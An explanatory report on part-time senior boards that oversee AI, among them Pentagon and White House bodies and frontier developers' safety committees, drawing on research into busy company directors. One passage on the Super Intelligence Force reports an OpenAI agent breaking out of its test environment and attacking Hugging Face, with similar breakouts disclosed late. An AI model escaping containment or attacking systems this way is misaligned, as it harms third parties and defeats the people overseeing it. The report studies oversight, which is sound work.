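# Part-time senior oversight boards for AI programmes: staffing and effectiveness

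## What are part-time senior oversight boards, and which AI programmes have them?

A part-time board is an oversight body whose members hold another main job. Organisations call these bodies committees, councils, panels, trusts or task forces. The name does not show what a body may do, so a reader needs its charter, which sets its powers, members, duties and meeting schedule. Several such boards now oversee the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States. The director of national intelligence chairs one, and by law the deputy secretary of defense co-chairs another. At OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, a university professor became chair of the safety committee in 2024.

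Organisations give these seats to busy people because of what they bring from their positions outside the board, which usually take up most of their week. A deputy secretary can move money and staff between offices and settle disputes between them, which a full-time AI analyst cannot do. A professor or a retired general does not depend on the company for a career, and so can object to a product launch with less personal risk than an employee could.

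### Two kinds of board and four jobs

The Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee consists almost entirely of ex officio members, who sit on it because of the offices they hold. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the yearly defence authorisation act, gave seats to the holders of thirteen named posts: the deputy secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the seconds-in-command of the five services and the National Guard, four under secretaries, and the chief digital and AI officer. Only the last of these has AI in the job title. Each of these seats passes to the next holder of the office, so the committee can survive a change of personnel. However, its members must devise guardrails for systems that their own services may want to use.

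Outside members are people the overseen organisation does not employ. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI named four to its Safety and Security Committee: Zico Kolter, who ran the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Outside members are further removed from the programme than an under secretary is from the Pentagon's. But they have fewer ways to find things out, because they mostly have to ask the company, whereas an under secretary can ask his or her own staff.

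The White House's Super Intelligence Force is mainly an ex officio board with a few outsiders. President Trump has told the government to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". CBS News, in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, lists four leaders: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Hindustan Times, in *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, adds Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth as members, and the former AI czar David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as external participants. Treasury Secretary Bessent is also a member, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led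 by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Michael's Pentagon post also gives him a seat on the steering committee, so he sits on both boards while running defence research.

Boards do roughly four jobs, and many do more than one. The lightest is advising, which means making recommendations to a person who decides. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes the Super Intelligence Force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, as a group of advisers. Another job is coordinating, which means getting separate offices to follow one plan. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memo he issued as White House budget director, told each large federal agency to convene an AI governance board with coordination as a main purpose. An official of deputy secretary rank chairs each board, and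 its members come from offices such as cybersecurity, budget, legal counsel, privacy and civil rights.

Deciding means approving, delaying or stopping a piece of work. OpenAI's committee, along with the company's full board of directors, can delay a release until safety concerns are addressed. *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), describes a comparable Pentagon procedure for autonomous weapons. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs normally have to approve such a weapon before formal development begins. The vice chairman, one of those under secretaries and a third one have to approve it again before the armed forces deploy it.

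Checking means finding out whether a programme did what its managers promised. OpenAI's committee receives reports on how models behave after release. Six technology companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement, in September 2026. It calls for each company's board of directors to review the controls on its AI models, alongside internal evaluations and an audit by an outside firm.

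### How a decision passes through a board

Suppose a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, wants to release a new model, and its safety committee can delay the launch. Staff start the analysis, perhaps weeks before any committee member hears of it. Engineers choose the tests, run them and interpret the scores. Members can have considerable influence on this work without being present if they act early. At OpenAI, the committee approves the framework that defines a successful launch, so staff measure against criteria the members have accepted. A board can also agree in advance on a trigger, meaning an event or measurement that requires the board to meet or the programme to stop.

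A board is also easiest to bypass here, because someone must first decide that a matter needs special scrutiny. In US agencies, the strictest rules in Vought's memo cover only "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memo lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. An official who concludes that a listed use does not meet the definition must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing. A pilot project of limited scale and duration is exempt from the minimum safeguards if the chief AI officer certifies it. The memo does not require anyone to tell the governance board in either case.

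Next, managers turn the analysis into a recommendation, such as "release the model with these restrictions". They drop some options at this point, and may write one sentence that hides a disagreement between two testers. Board members who want to do more than say yes or no can ask which options the managers rejected and who objected. OpenAI's committee has some opportunity to do this because, although company leaders brief it on the test results, it also has regular contact with people from the safety and security teams.

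The secretariat then turns the recommendation into a board paper. The secretariat is the permanent staff who prepare a board's agenda and papers, keep its records and follow up its decisions. Someone in the secretariat decides how long the paper is, what goes on its first page and how many days the members have to read it. A member with another full-time job may know little about the model beyond this paper, so it matters a great deal who the writers work for. They may be employees of the programme itself, detailees on loan from another office to which they will return, or independent staff whom the board hires and who answer only to the board.

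If a meeting has a quorum (the number of members a board needs to act), the members can contribute what they know from their other work. A budget chief may see that nobody has funded the promised safeguards, and a lawyer may spot a liability that the engineers missed. This doesn't happen if members send deputies with instructions to agree.

The board then approves the release, attaches conditions, delays it or refuses it. An approval may be mere ratification, meaning there was no real chance that the board would have changed the staff's recommendation. It is hard to tell ratification from good preparation by the vote alone, because staff who expect hard questions often fix a proposal before the board sees it. A high approval rate (the share of proposals that a board approves) is consistent with both.

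A single official can also have the authority to decide. Under Vought's memo, the chief AI officer, who is the governance board's vice-chair, may waive a safeguard for a particular system after a written risk assessment. The officer consults other officials and reports the waiver to the White House budget office within 30 days, but does not need a board vote. Under the same memo, agencies are to let trained officials accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level". One argument for this is that a deputy secretary cannot study every chatbot in a department, but it means the most senior people may never see some of the riskiest choices. In the Pentagon's weapons procedure, the deputy secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need, at the request of any of the approving officials.

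The last step is follow-up, in which the secretariat records the conditions, checks whether staff have met them and reports failures to the board. If nobody does this, managers can let a condition lapse without anyone deciding to drop it. A developer may also update the model soon after launch, and then the product in use is no longer quite the one the members approved.

### AI boards in government and companies

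Three of the boards in the table oversee AI in government or advise on policy towards it, and two belong to frontier developers. The last is the Long-Term Benefit Trust of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and influence it mainly by choosing directors.

| Board | Members' main jobs | Formal power |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Steering Committee (Pentagon) | Deputy secretary of defense, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, service vice chiefs, under secretaries | Develops policy and strategy; its findings go to Congress |
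| Super Intelligence Force (White House) | Director of national intelligence, FTC chairman, a Pentagon under secretary, head of the federal personnel office, cabinet members | Recommends policy to the president |
| AI governance boards (federal agencies) | Deputy secretaries or equivalent, chief AI officers, heads of legal, budget, privacy and other offices | Coordinate and govern the agency's use of AI |
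| Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI) | In 2024: a professor, a chief executive, a retired general, a former general counsel | Oversees launches and can delay a release |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Anthropic) | People from outside the company, who have included heads of charities and policy institutes | Elects directors, up to a majority of the company's board |

Only OpenAI's committee has an express power to hold back a particular release. Congress gave the Pentagon's steering committee six duties, all of them to analyse, assess or draft policy, and no authority to stop a programme. Members of an ex officio board keep the powers of their own offices, though, so such a board has more reach than the last column shows. The Super Intelligence Force cannot fine anyone. But CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports Clayton saying that the FTC or the Justice Department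 would deal with wrongdoing by AI companies, and the FTC's chairman is one of his three vice chairs. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that the four leaders warned AI companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. The companies had some reason to listen, even though the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to the White House account that NDTV carried in *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

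### The disagreement over busy members

The case for senior members is that programmes inside the Pentagon compete for money and leaders' attention, and preparation for much more capable AI can easily lose to something more urgent. Basumallik and colleagues think that the steering committee could act as a "forcing function", since its members settle such contests and owe Congress a report by 31 January 2027. They note that the department has used similar committees before to spur work on software modernisation and autonomous systems. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, makes a similar point about the Super Intelligence Force, which brings together the administration's scattered AI work. People expect Clayton to coordinate it much as he does the intelligence agencies.

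The case against the steering committee comes partly from the same commentary. Congress required little more than a meeting at least every three months and the report. Depending on when the committee first convened, it might meet only three or four times before the report is due. It received no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues fear that its busy members will delegate the work to subordinates with less power and a narrower task. Those subordinates would then write a report that satisfies Congress but postpones the harder disputes, and the principals would sign it. Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the committee existed, though the law did not require the Pentagon to announce it.

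Every senior official delegates, so delegation alone does not settle the matter. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that when the Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, which started its 120-day term, its members agreed to commission a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. That council is also a part-time panel, drawn largely from outside government. A cabinet member could hardly do such a study in person. Delegation does harm when subordinates reach a dispute between two departments that they have no authority to resolve, and the senior members do not step back in. Such disputes are likely. Curi describes Bessent and Wiles as encouraging some oversight of AI models, and Sacks and Michael as wary of anything that might slow development. Senior members could settle that disagreement where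 their staff could not, though they could also bring it to the board and agree on very little.

Some critics object more to the lack of power than to the lack of time. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the Super Intelligence Force had no durable strategy authorised by Congress. Kupor responds that fixed rules would soon be obsolete. He and other officials also believe that outside audits, reported directly to company boards, expose companies to consequences under securities law serious enough to rival government oversight. If they are right, a large share of the supervision falls to company directors, many of whom also have full-time jobs elsewhere.

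## How much can board members with other full-time jobs take in?

Economists have studied overstretched company directors for more than twenty years, and their work is some of the best evidence on what a board loses when its members are short of time. Most count how many boards a director sits on, because companies publish that figure, and they usually call a director "busy" if the total is three or more. A few instead study directors who have a full-time executive job at another company, whose situation is closer to that of the deputy secretaries and professors on AI boards.

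The main difficulty in this research is that able people collect board seats, so companies with busy directors may do well because of the directors' talent, even if their workload does some harm. Poor results at such companies may also reflect a chief executive who picked directors with no time to ask questions. Later researchers addressed this by studying events that changed a director's workload but had little else to do with the company under study.

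### Busy directors and failing chief executives

Fich and Shivdasani (2006), in *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?*, followed 508 large American industrial companies from 1989 to 1995. They called a board busy if at least half of its outside directors sat on three or more boards, as about a fifth were. They compared each company with itself in different years, so that lasting differences between companies would not distort the result. In years when a company's board was busy, its market-to-book ratio was about 0.04 lower, meaning investors valued it at roughly four cents less for each dollar of assets on its books. Return on assets, a measure of yearly profit as a share of assets, was about 0.24 percentage points lower. Fich and Shivdasani did not consider that a particularly large effect.

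Their results on dismissals matter more for AI boards. Sacking a chief executive is the nearest thing in this research to refusing a product launch, because in both cases the members have to overrule the people who supply most of their information. A 50% fall in profitability relative to the industry raised the chance of a forced departure by about 3.5 percentage points when most outside directors were not busy, but by only 0.6 points when most of them were. Independence from management did not make up for lack of time. Boards with a majority of outside directors were normally the quickest to remove a failing chief executive, but those whose outside directors were mostly busy did little better than boards full of company insiders. The estimates are rough, since only 58 chief executives in the sample were forced out.

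Fich and Shivdasani also found that when a busy director left a board, the company's share price rose by about 2.2% on average if most of the remaining outside directors were not busy, and by 0.7% if most still were. The first group had only 18 companies and the second 27, but other results in the paper also suggest that busy directors do more damage when they are in the majority. The Pentagon's steering committee, which is made up of serving officials, is at or beyond the busiest end of the range they studied.

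In one of Fich and Shivdasani's cases, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2000 that Elaine Chao would join President George W. Bush's cabinet, which meant she would leave the boards of six companies. Shares in all six rose, by an average of 3.8% more than market movements would predict. Fich and Shivdasani warn against reading much into this, because investors may simply have thought that a friend in the cabinet would be useful.

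### What happens when the workload changes

A company whose board is busy may differ from other companies in ways that nobody has measured. Falato, Kadyrzhanova and Lel (2014), in *Distracted Directors*, dealt with this problem by studying what happened after directors died. When a director of company A dies, colleagues who shared a committee with that director have to take over some of the work, which leaves them less time for other companies where they are also directors. Directors of company A who sat on different committees get no such extra work. The researchers could therefore compare the two groups' outside companies, knowing that the death had nothing to do with how well those companies were run.

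One study examined 633 deaths of independent directors between 1988 and 2007, which affected 2,551 companies connected through shared directors. After a sudden death, share prices fell by an average of 1.55% at companies whose directors had picked up extra committee work. Comparison companies showed no significant change, a difference of 1.74 percentage points between the groups. The fall was larger when the shared committee was the audit committee, which probably takes more of its members' time than any other.

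Share prices reflect what investors expect and don't directly measure how well a board supervises, but Falato and colleagues also examined what the companies did afterwards. The quality of their reported earnings got worse and their chief executives extracted more pay, both signs that directors were checking management less closely. The accounting result may be more useful for an AI board, because directors who have less time to test a company's profit figures would presumably have less time to test its claims about a model.

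Hauser (2018), in *Busy Directors and Firm Performance*, studied the opposite change. When one company buys another, the acquired company's board usually dissolves, leaving its directors with one job fewer. Hauser followed companies that had no part in the merger but where these directors still served. Return on assets at those companies rose by about 0.3%, worth nearly $6 million a year in operating income to the median company in his sample. The directors were also about 4% more likely to join a committee and 3% more likely to become chair of one. The gains were greatest when the lost seat was a long way from the director's home, which suggests that they came from the time saved. Daniliuc, Li and Wee (2021), in *Busy directors and firm performance*, repeated the work on a larger sample and got the same result, with bigger improvements when the acquired company was in a different industry.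 This may be because switching between unrelated subjects is tiring, so giving one up frees more attention.

These effects are modest for an ordinary company, and neither Hauser nor Fich and Shivdasani wanted to restrict the number of seats a director may hold, but many companies have done so. Falato and colleagues cite a survey in which 74% of large US companies had a limit, up from 27% in 2006. According to *The Evolution of Overboarding Policies* (2025), adoption rose by 26% among the S&P 500 between 2020 and 2025. These limits generally count only seats on company boards, so a deputy secretary who runs a department and sits on no company board would meet all of them.

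### Directors with a full-time job elsewhere

Stein and Zhao (2019), in *Independent executive directors*, studied the situation closest to that of an AI board. They matched independent directors of US companies to their employers between 1996 and 2016 and identified those whose main job was as an executive of another public company. They treated that job as likely to need more attention in years when the employer's share return was in the worst fifth of the sample. An executive whose own company is in trouble will presumably attend to that first.

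Directors in this position were about 30% more likely to miss more than a quarter of a board's meetings. Such poor attendance was still rare among them, because the rate for all executive directors in a normal year was only around 2%. Attendance is therefore a weak guide to whether members are following the work. For each distracted director, the company's return on assets was about 0.35 percentage points lower and its chief executive's pay was 2% higher. When a company's performance fell from the top quarter of companies to the bottom quarter, its board became 95% more likely to dismiss the chief executive if no director was distracted, but 73% more likely if one was.

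The company boards in this sample had more spare capacity than most AI boards do. A typical board had nine or ten directors, and Stein and Zhao could match only one or two of them to executive jobs at other public companies. Many of the others may have been retired or had lighter commitments, so they could cover for a colleague in a bad year. Stein and Zhao found stronger effects on small boards, where fewer people can cover. A committee of four outside members, or one made up of serving officials, may have no one with time to spare.

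Inattentive boards can also make managers passive rather than reckless. Wang Renjie and Verwijmeren (2018), in *Director attention and firm value*, found that when events in other industries distracted directors, management tended to become inactive and the company lost value. A frontier developer under pressure from competitors seems unlikely to slow down because its board is inattentive, but an official responsible for preparing a department for more capable AI might well do so, which would leave the department unprepared.

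Relieving a busy board member of another duty may help less if that member also has a demanding full-time job. In *Are Directors Holding Multiple Board Seats Too Busy or Well-Connected?*, Brown, Dai and Zur (2018), like Hauser, studied directors who lost a seat through a merger. The companies they still served benefited on average, but less where the director was a serving chief executive or finance chief. Brown and colleagues think that these people put the extra hours into their main job. If senior officials do the same, taking one committee away from an under secretary would help the remaining committees less than expected.

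### Advice takes less time than checking

Some companies do better with busy directors. Field, Lowry and Mkrtchyan (2013), in *Are busy boards detrimental?*, found that busy boards added to the value of newly listed companies, which know little about public markets and rely on their directors for advice. The advantage extended to all but the most established companies. In a 2011 account of the research, they reported that 49% of newly listed companies with venture capital backing had busy boards. The founders and early investors, who would bear much of the cost of a poor board, evidently thought these directors were worth having.

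Experienced directors can give advice in little time because they quickly recognise problems they have dealt with at other companies. Field and colleagues quote an executive who valued a twenty-minute talk with a director who served on 19 other boards above hours with someone less experienced. Checking takes longer because the important facts are new and specific. A member cannot tell from past product launches whether the engineers tested a particular model properly, so somebody has to read the results.

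Brown and colleagues found evidence that being busy affects directors' advice and monitoring differently. A director's ability to advise on strategy depended partly on connections, so a director who lost a seat on a very well-connected board gave no better advice despite having more time. How well the board monitored financial reporting depended mostly on how busy the directors were, and connections made no significant difference.

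The distinction is not exact. Stein and Zhao found that companies with distracted directors also made worse acquisitions, judging by how investors reacted to the announcements. The effect came mainly from directors with expertise in such deals, whose advice the company presumably needed most. Even an expert has to learn enough about a case to see how their expertise applies. But the distinction helps to explain why the literature long seemed contradictory. In *Going Overboard?* (2012), Cashman, Gillan and Jun traced the disagreements to differences in the companies studied and the methods used to compare them. On balance, they found that busy boards were associated with worse performance.

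The same person can therefore be a good choice for one task on an AI board and a poor choice for another. The Super Intelligence Force mostly advises the president, so a few hours from a former secretary of state may be very valuable there. Frontier developers, as young, fast-growing companies, also benefit from directors with wide contacts. But a developer's safety committee exists largely to check the company's decisions and stop them if necessary. Judging by these studies, a distinguished member with little time will be weakest at this work.

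### How long it takes to read a safety report

In *Board Overload*, Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo (2026) combined interviews with directors, company filings and surveys by firms that advise boards. They argue that regulators and investors have steadily added to what a board must oversee, from cybersecurity to climate risk and now AI, while the size of boards and the number of meetings have barely changed. When the defence company Lockheed Martin gave its governance committee responsibility for environmental and social issues in 2018, the committee continued to meet four times a year, as it had before.

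One survey they cite found that a director of a large company receives about 600 pages before a meeting and spends three to four hours on them, or 18 to 24 seconds a page. Nobody reads dense material at that speed, so directors must be skimming or skipping most of it. In the same survey series, 57% of directors in 2024 had trouble picking out the main messages in their papers, up from 50% a year earlier, and 42% thought managers were not open enough about bad news in them. The survey came from a firm that sells services to boards, which gives it a reason to emphasise bad board papers. But one director interviewed by Shapira and colleagues put the load at 800 pages a meeting, so 600 may not be an exaggeration.

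These figures can be used to estimate roughly how much a member of an AI safety committee would have to read. Large US companies held an average of 7.7 board meetings in 2024. At three to four hours of reading for each, a director spends 23 to 31 hours a year on ordinary board papers. If the company released four important models in a year, and staff wrote a 200-page report on each model's dangerous capabilities, tests and safeguards, the member would have another 800 pages to read. A normal reading pace is two minutes for a full page of about 500 words, which leaves no time to check a table or look up a term.

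| Reading in one year | At the pace in the survey | At two minutes a page |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary board papers (4,620 pages) | 23 to 31 hours | 154 hours |
| Four safety reports (800 pages) | 4 to 5 hours | 27 hours |

Reading the four reports properly would take 27 hours, about as long as a director now spends on all other board papers in a year, but less than four working days. A conscientious professor could manage that, and so could a cabinet member who really wanted to. Timing is the bigger obstacle, because each report would take nearly seven hours, possibly in the week before a launch, when the member's main job may be at its most demanding. A member who treated the report like any other board paper would spend at most an hour and twenty minutes on it.

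Four members could split a 200-page report and read 50 pages each, which would take an hour and forty minutes, but they might miss connections between its parts. The member who studied the test results on page 30 might never see that the safeguard on page 170 does not cover the most worrying result. A short summary avoids this problem but gives more power to whoever writes it.

Members also need time to discuss what they have read, and Shapira and colleagues consider this the tighter limit. In their view, a board could give every director better papers and more expertise and still have too little time together to talk through a difficult matter. They describe "defensive agenda-setting", in which boards put a subject on the agenda mainly to show investors or a court that they discussed it. AI is an obvious candidate for this, because some large investors have already promised to vote against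 directors whose companies oversee it badly.

That argument applies most strongly to a company's full board of directors, which the White House Accord asks to review the controls on AI models. The full board must also cover executive pay, the accounts and all its other business. The argument applies less to a committee that deals only with safety, or to the Pentagon's steering committee, which deals only with advanced AI. Those committees may have enough time on the agenda, but their members arrive having spent the week on other work.

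### What officials learn in their main job

The calculation above assumes that a member starts with no knowledge of a programme and learns about it only from the board's papers. This is roughly true of an outside member, although a professor of machine learning will need less time than a lawyer to understand a test result. It is less true of an ex officio member. The under secretary for research and engineering, for example, may already have had several briefings on a system from his own staff by the time the Pentagon's steering committee meets. Research on company boards provides little evidence on this, because directors with full-time jobs elsewhere seldom work on the same product in both roles.

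Some members have more of this advantage than others. The chief digital and AI officer spends most of the week on the committee's subject, but the second-in-command of a military service may deal with it only occasionally. The information members get this way also tends to come from people who want the programme to go ahead. An under secretary who has heard about a system from its developers for six months is well informed, but has heard mostly one side. Members from other offices often know the least, but could give the other side if they had time to prepare.

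Ex officio boards are probably more likely than the companies in these studies to have several members distracted at the same time. Stein and Zhao's distracted directors worked for different employers, whose bad years did not usually coincide. A board had one distracted director in about 15% of the yearly observations and two or more in only about 4%. The members of the Pentagon's committee all work for the same department, so a war or a fight over the defence budget would occupy most of them at once and leave few with time to read the committee's papers.

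## What has happened when busy senior officials were asked to oversee AI in government?

In Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, the U.S. Congress ordered the secretary of defense to set up the AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary of defense, the department's second most senior civilian, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, its second most senior officer, co-chair the committee. Congress named thirteen officials to it by post, and the secretary may add representatives of the services, defence innovation centres and other parts of the department. By 31 January 2027 the deputy secretary must send Congress a report on the committee's findings and publish the unclassified part. The committee's authority ends on 31 December 2027.

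### How much time the Pentagon's committee has

The committee's six duties mostly concern AI that nobody has built yet. Several mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most mental work about as well as people can. Congress did not define the term in Section 1535, so members may have to spend some of their time agreeing on what it means.

| Duty | What it includes |
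|---|---|
| Write a policy for AI more advanced than any in existence | How to evaluate, adopt and govern such systems and reduce their risks, up to and including AGI |
| Forecast where AI is heading | Current and emerging models, AI agents, brain-inspired computing, ideas from cognitive science, infrastructure and microchips |
| Assess where adversaries may take AI | Their technology, operations and military doctrine, including any pursuit of AGI |
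| Analyse the effects of advanced AI on the Pentagon's own networks | Technology, doctrine, training, resources and the consequences for commanders |
| Write a strategy for adopting and overseeing advanced AI | Guardrails, ways for people to override a system, money and staff, measurable goals |
| Analyse the threat from adversaries' AI | Options for defending against it |

The law requires a meeting at least every three months but does not set its length. If each meeting lasted two hours and dealt only with these duties, three or four meetings before the report is due would give the members six or eight hours together, or 60 to 80 minutes per duty. If all thirteen spoke for an equal time, each would have about five or six minutes per duty. The forecasting duty covers six fields, so a single field such as microchips would get 10 to 13 minutes. If the members kept one meeting for the draft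 report, as they presumably should, each duty would get 40 to 60 minutes. One-hour meetings would halve all these figures.

An hour can be enough to choose between two options that staff have worked out properly, but not nearly enough to write a strategy. Almost all the work would therefore have to happen between meetings, and Congress gave the committee no staff or budget for it. The obvious source of help is the office of the chief digital and AI officer. Until August 2025, that officer reported directly to the deputy secretary. The department then moved the office under the under secretary for research and engineering, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The chief digital and AI officer and the under secretary both sit on the steering committee. If they disagreed there, the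 one member whose whole job is AI would have to contradict his or her own boss in front of the department's leaders.

Whether the committee achieves anything will therefore depend a lot on how much its members care about it. Basumallik and colleagues warn that such committees sometimes reassure Congress more than they get done, and that the work could easily become box-ticking unless the chairs or members commit their own time and professional reputations to it.

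Basumallik and colleagues put a good deal of hope in outside pressure. They think that even one or a few members of Congress could improve the steering committee's chances by asking about it persistently enough to keep it a priority for the department. This would matter most in the eleven months between the committee's report and its expiry, when it should be acting on its findings but is not required to report to Congress again. Another section of the same act requires a separate Pentagon team that assesses AI models to brief Congress within 30 days of reaching certain milestones. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that a similar rule might have helped the steering committee.

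Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth on 3 March 2026 to request a staff-level briefing within 60 days on plans for the committee. His letter, which appears in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), also suggests six areas for the committee to study, including how to estimate the gap between Chinese and American AI, how to detect secret data centres, and whether AI that speeds up AI research could give one country a lasting lead.

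Most of Banks's questions belong under the two duties about adversaries, and intelligence analysts are better placed to answer them than senior officials. Banks recognised this and proposed that the committee identify the most important questions and set priorities for the intelligence agencies. This seems a sensible use of busy people's time, since choosing questions takes less time than answering them. But if the members spent most of their few hours on China, they would have little time for guardrails on the Pentagon's own systems.

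There was still no public sign of the committee at the end of June 2026, and the first firm evidence that it exists may be the unclassified part of the report. It is unclear whether the committee has met or whether Banks got his briefing. If the first meeting were not held until October, the members could comply with the law by meeting only twice before the report was due, which would leave 40 minutes for each duty.

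### A Pentagon council that stopped meeting

GAO's auditors examined another Pentagon body, the Responsible AI Working Council. "Responsible AI" is the department's name for its effort to make AI systems safe and trustworthy, partly so that troops will be willing to use them. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* describes the council as a working-level forum, for the people who do this work in different parts of the department. Its history can show what happens to a board with weak support, but it provides little evidence of how vice chiefs and under secretaries behave.

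The council stopped meeting in late 2024 and did not start again until August 2025. The Responsible AI Division, part of the chief digital and AI officer's office, was supposed to organise the meetings. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), officials told GAO that other priorities had kept the division from doing so, including guidance on generative AI and contributions to government-wide advice on managing AI risks. The division apparently had too few people to do everything. Indifference to AI risk probably does not explain the gap, since these other tasks were so close to the council's own subject.

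By February 2026 the division had filled only three of its ten posts. The department counted 378 uses of AI at that time. The services and defence agencies carry out most of the responsible AI work, so the division does not have to examine every system itself, but they look to the chief digital and AI officer for guidance and tools. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the empty posts while the office reorganised after its move to the under secretary for research and engineering.

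Four parts of the department told GAO that they ran into problems during the gap that would have been easier to solve together. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post about the audit, gives two examples. Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating work under the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI, and Air Force officials struggled to learn from other parts of the department while building their own oversight structure. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 actions in the 2022 plan were still incomplete. It is hard to know how many of these the gap delayed, because the department was also short of staff and changing its priorities.

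The council also has no charter, so it has no set meeting schedule and nobody broke a rule by failing to call a meeting. GAO warned that it could lapse again for the same reason. The steering committee is better protected because the law requires it to meet quarterly. But if the Pentagon ignored that requirement, Congress might not find out until the report failed to arrive.

GAO also surveyed ten services, commands and defence agencies, each of which answered questions about one AI project. Nine had established oversight bodies in their guidance or taken steps to do so, but only seven had done the same for oversight activities, which suggests that creating a board is easier than deciding what it will do. A Marine Corps respondent said that responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and an Air Force respondent said that companies would not reveal enough about the data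 and algorithms behind their models. A single project team would find such problems difficult to solve, but a working council might have raised them with someone who could.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten project officials who replied had identified risks in using their system in operations. Four said their system's requirements did not match the department's responsible AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and GAO cautions that ten cases cannot represent the whole department.

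The Pentagon replied by email that it agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staff shortage. It had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after GAO published the report. The Pentagon has had longer to act on an earlier recommendation, which was to set a timeline for identifying its AI workforce. In August 2024 it sent GAO a plan to label the relevant jobs by September 2026. As of September 2025 it had given GAO no further update, and the recommendation was still open in May 2026.

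The department's leaders may not want much more of this oversight. In a speech in January 2026, Hegseth called "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years" unacceptable. He argued that moving too slowly on military AI is riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what people intended. GAO argues that responsible AI helps the department adopt systems quickly, because commanders and troops are readier to use what they trust, so filling the posts would serve Hegseth's own aim. Hegseth is right that slow committees are a problem, but the council was slow partly because it was understaffed.

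More senior attention might have helped here. A deputy secretary who knew about seven vacancies could take a few minutes to order an office to fill them. But adding senior people does not guarantee that anyone will take responsibility. In May 2025, while the council was not meeting, Representative Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, told a hearing that the Pentagon had plenty of "principals" but often "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". The steering committee brings together thirteen of those principals, and Congress assigned its six duties to the group as a whole.

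### The Super Intelligence Force's first two months

The White House started its Super Intelligence Force with more urgency because of public alarm about AI. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. CNA reports that OpenAI and other companies then disclosed a series of similar breakouts, often weeks or months after they happened. Trump announced the Force on 4 October.

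Press reports are the main source on the Force's charter. According to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which relays the *Wall Street Journal*, officials want the AI industry to remain mainly responsible for managing AI risks. The Force is to review how the government learns about hacks and other incidents, and to recommend better responses under existing law. Hindustan Times reports that it must also consider whether AI developers should be legally required to report breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Its remit also covers risks to banks, energy, transport, farming and the water supply, as well as civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the harm that too much regulation could do.

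That is a lot to cover in a report due after 120 days, on 12 February 2027, although the White House can extend the work or hand it to a government agency. The leaders have coped by dividing up the work. They commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, which will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and the control of AI models. Stan reports that Clayton, the intelligence director, will run a working group on the White House Accord with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, will build a system for AI developers to warn the government about incidents.

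The Justice Department has created its own task force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes it as the department's main point of contact with the Force and says it is also responsible for coordinating investigations involving AI. Two senior officials chair it on the attorney general's behalf, and its members represent the FBI, the national security division and other offices, so it appears to be another part-time board.

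Dividing the work makes someone responsible for each subject, but some of those people are as busy as the officials who delegated it. Michael is responsible for defence research, weapons approvals, the steering committee and, since August 2025, the chief digital and AI officer's office. He now also has to design a national reporting system. The steering committee's report is due twelve days before the Force's, so both will need his attention in the same few weeks unless the White House grants an extension.

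Handing the risk study to the council of science advisers creates another problem, because David Sacks co-chairs that council and is also one of the Force's outside participants. He is wary of anything that slows AI development. He may well keep that view out of the study, but the Force's members have little time to test its conclusions, and he will be among the people advising them on how to respond.

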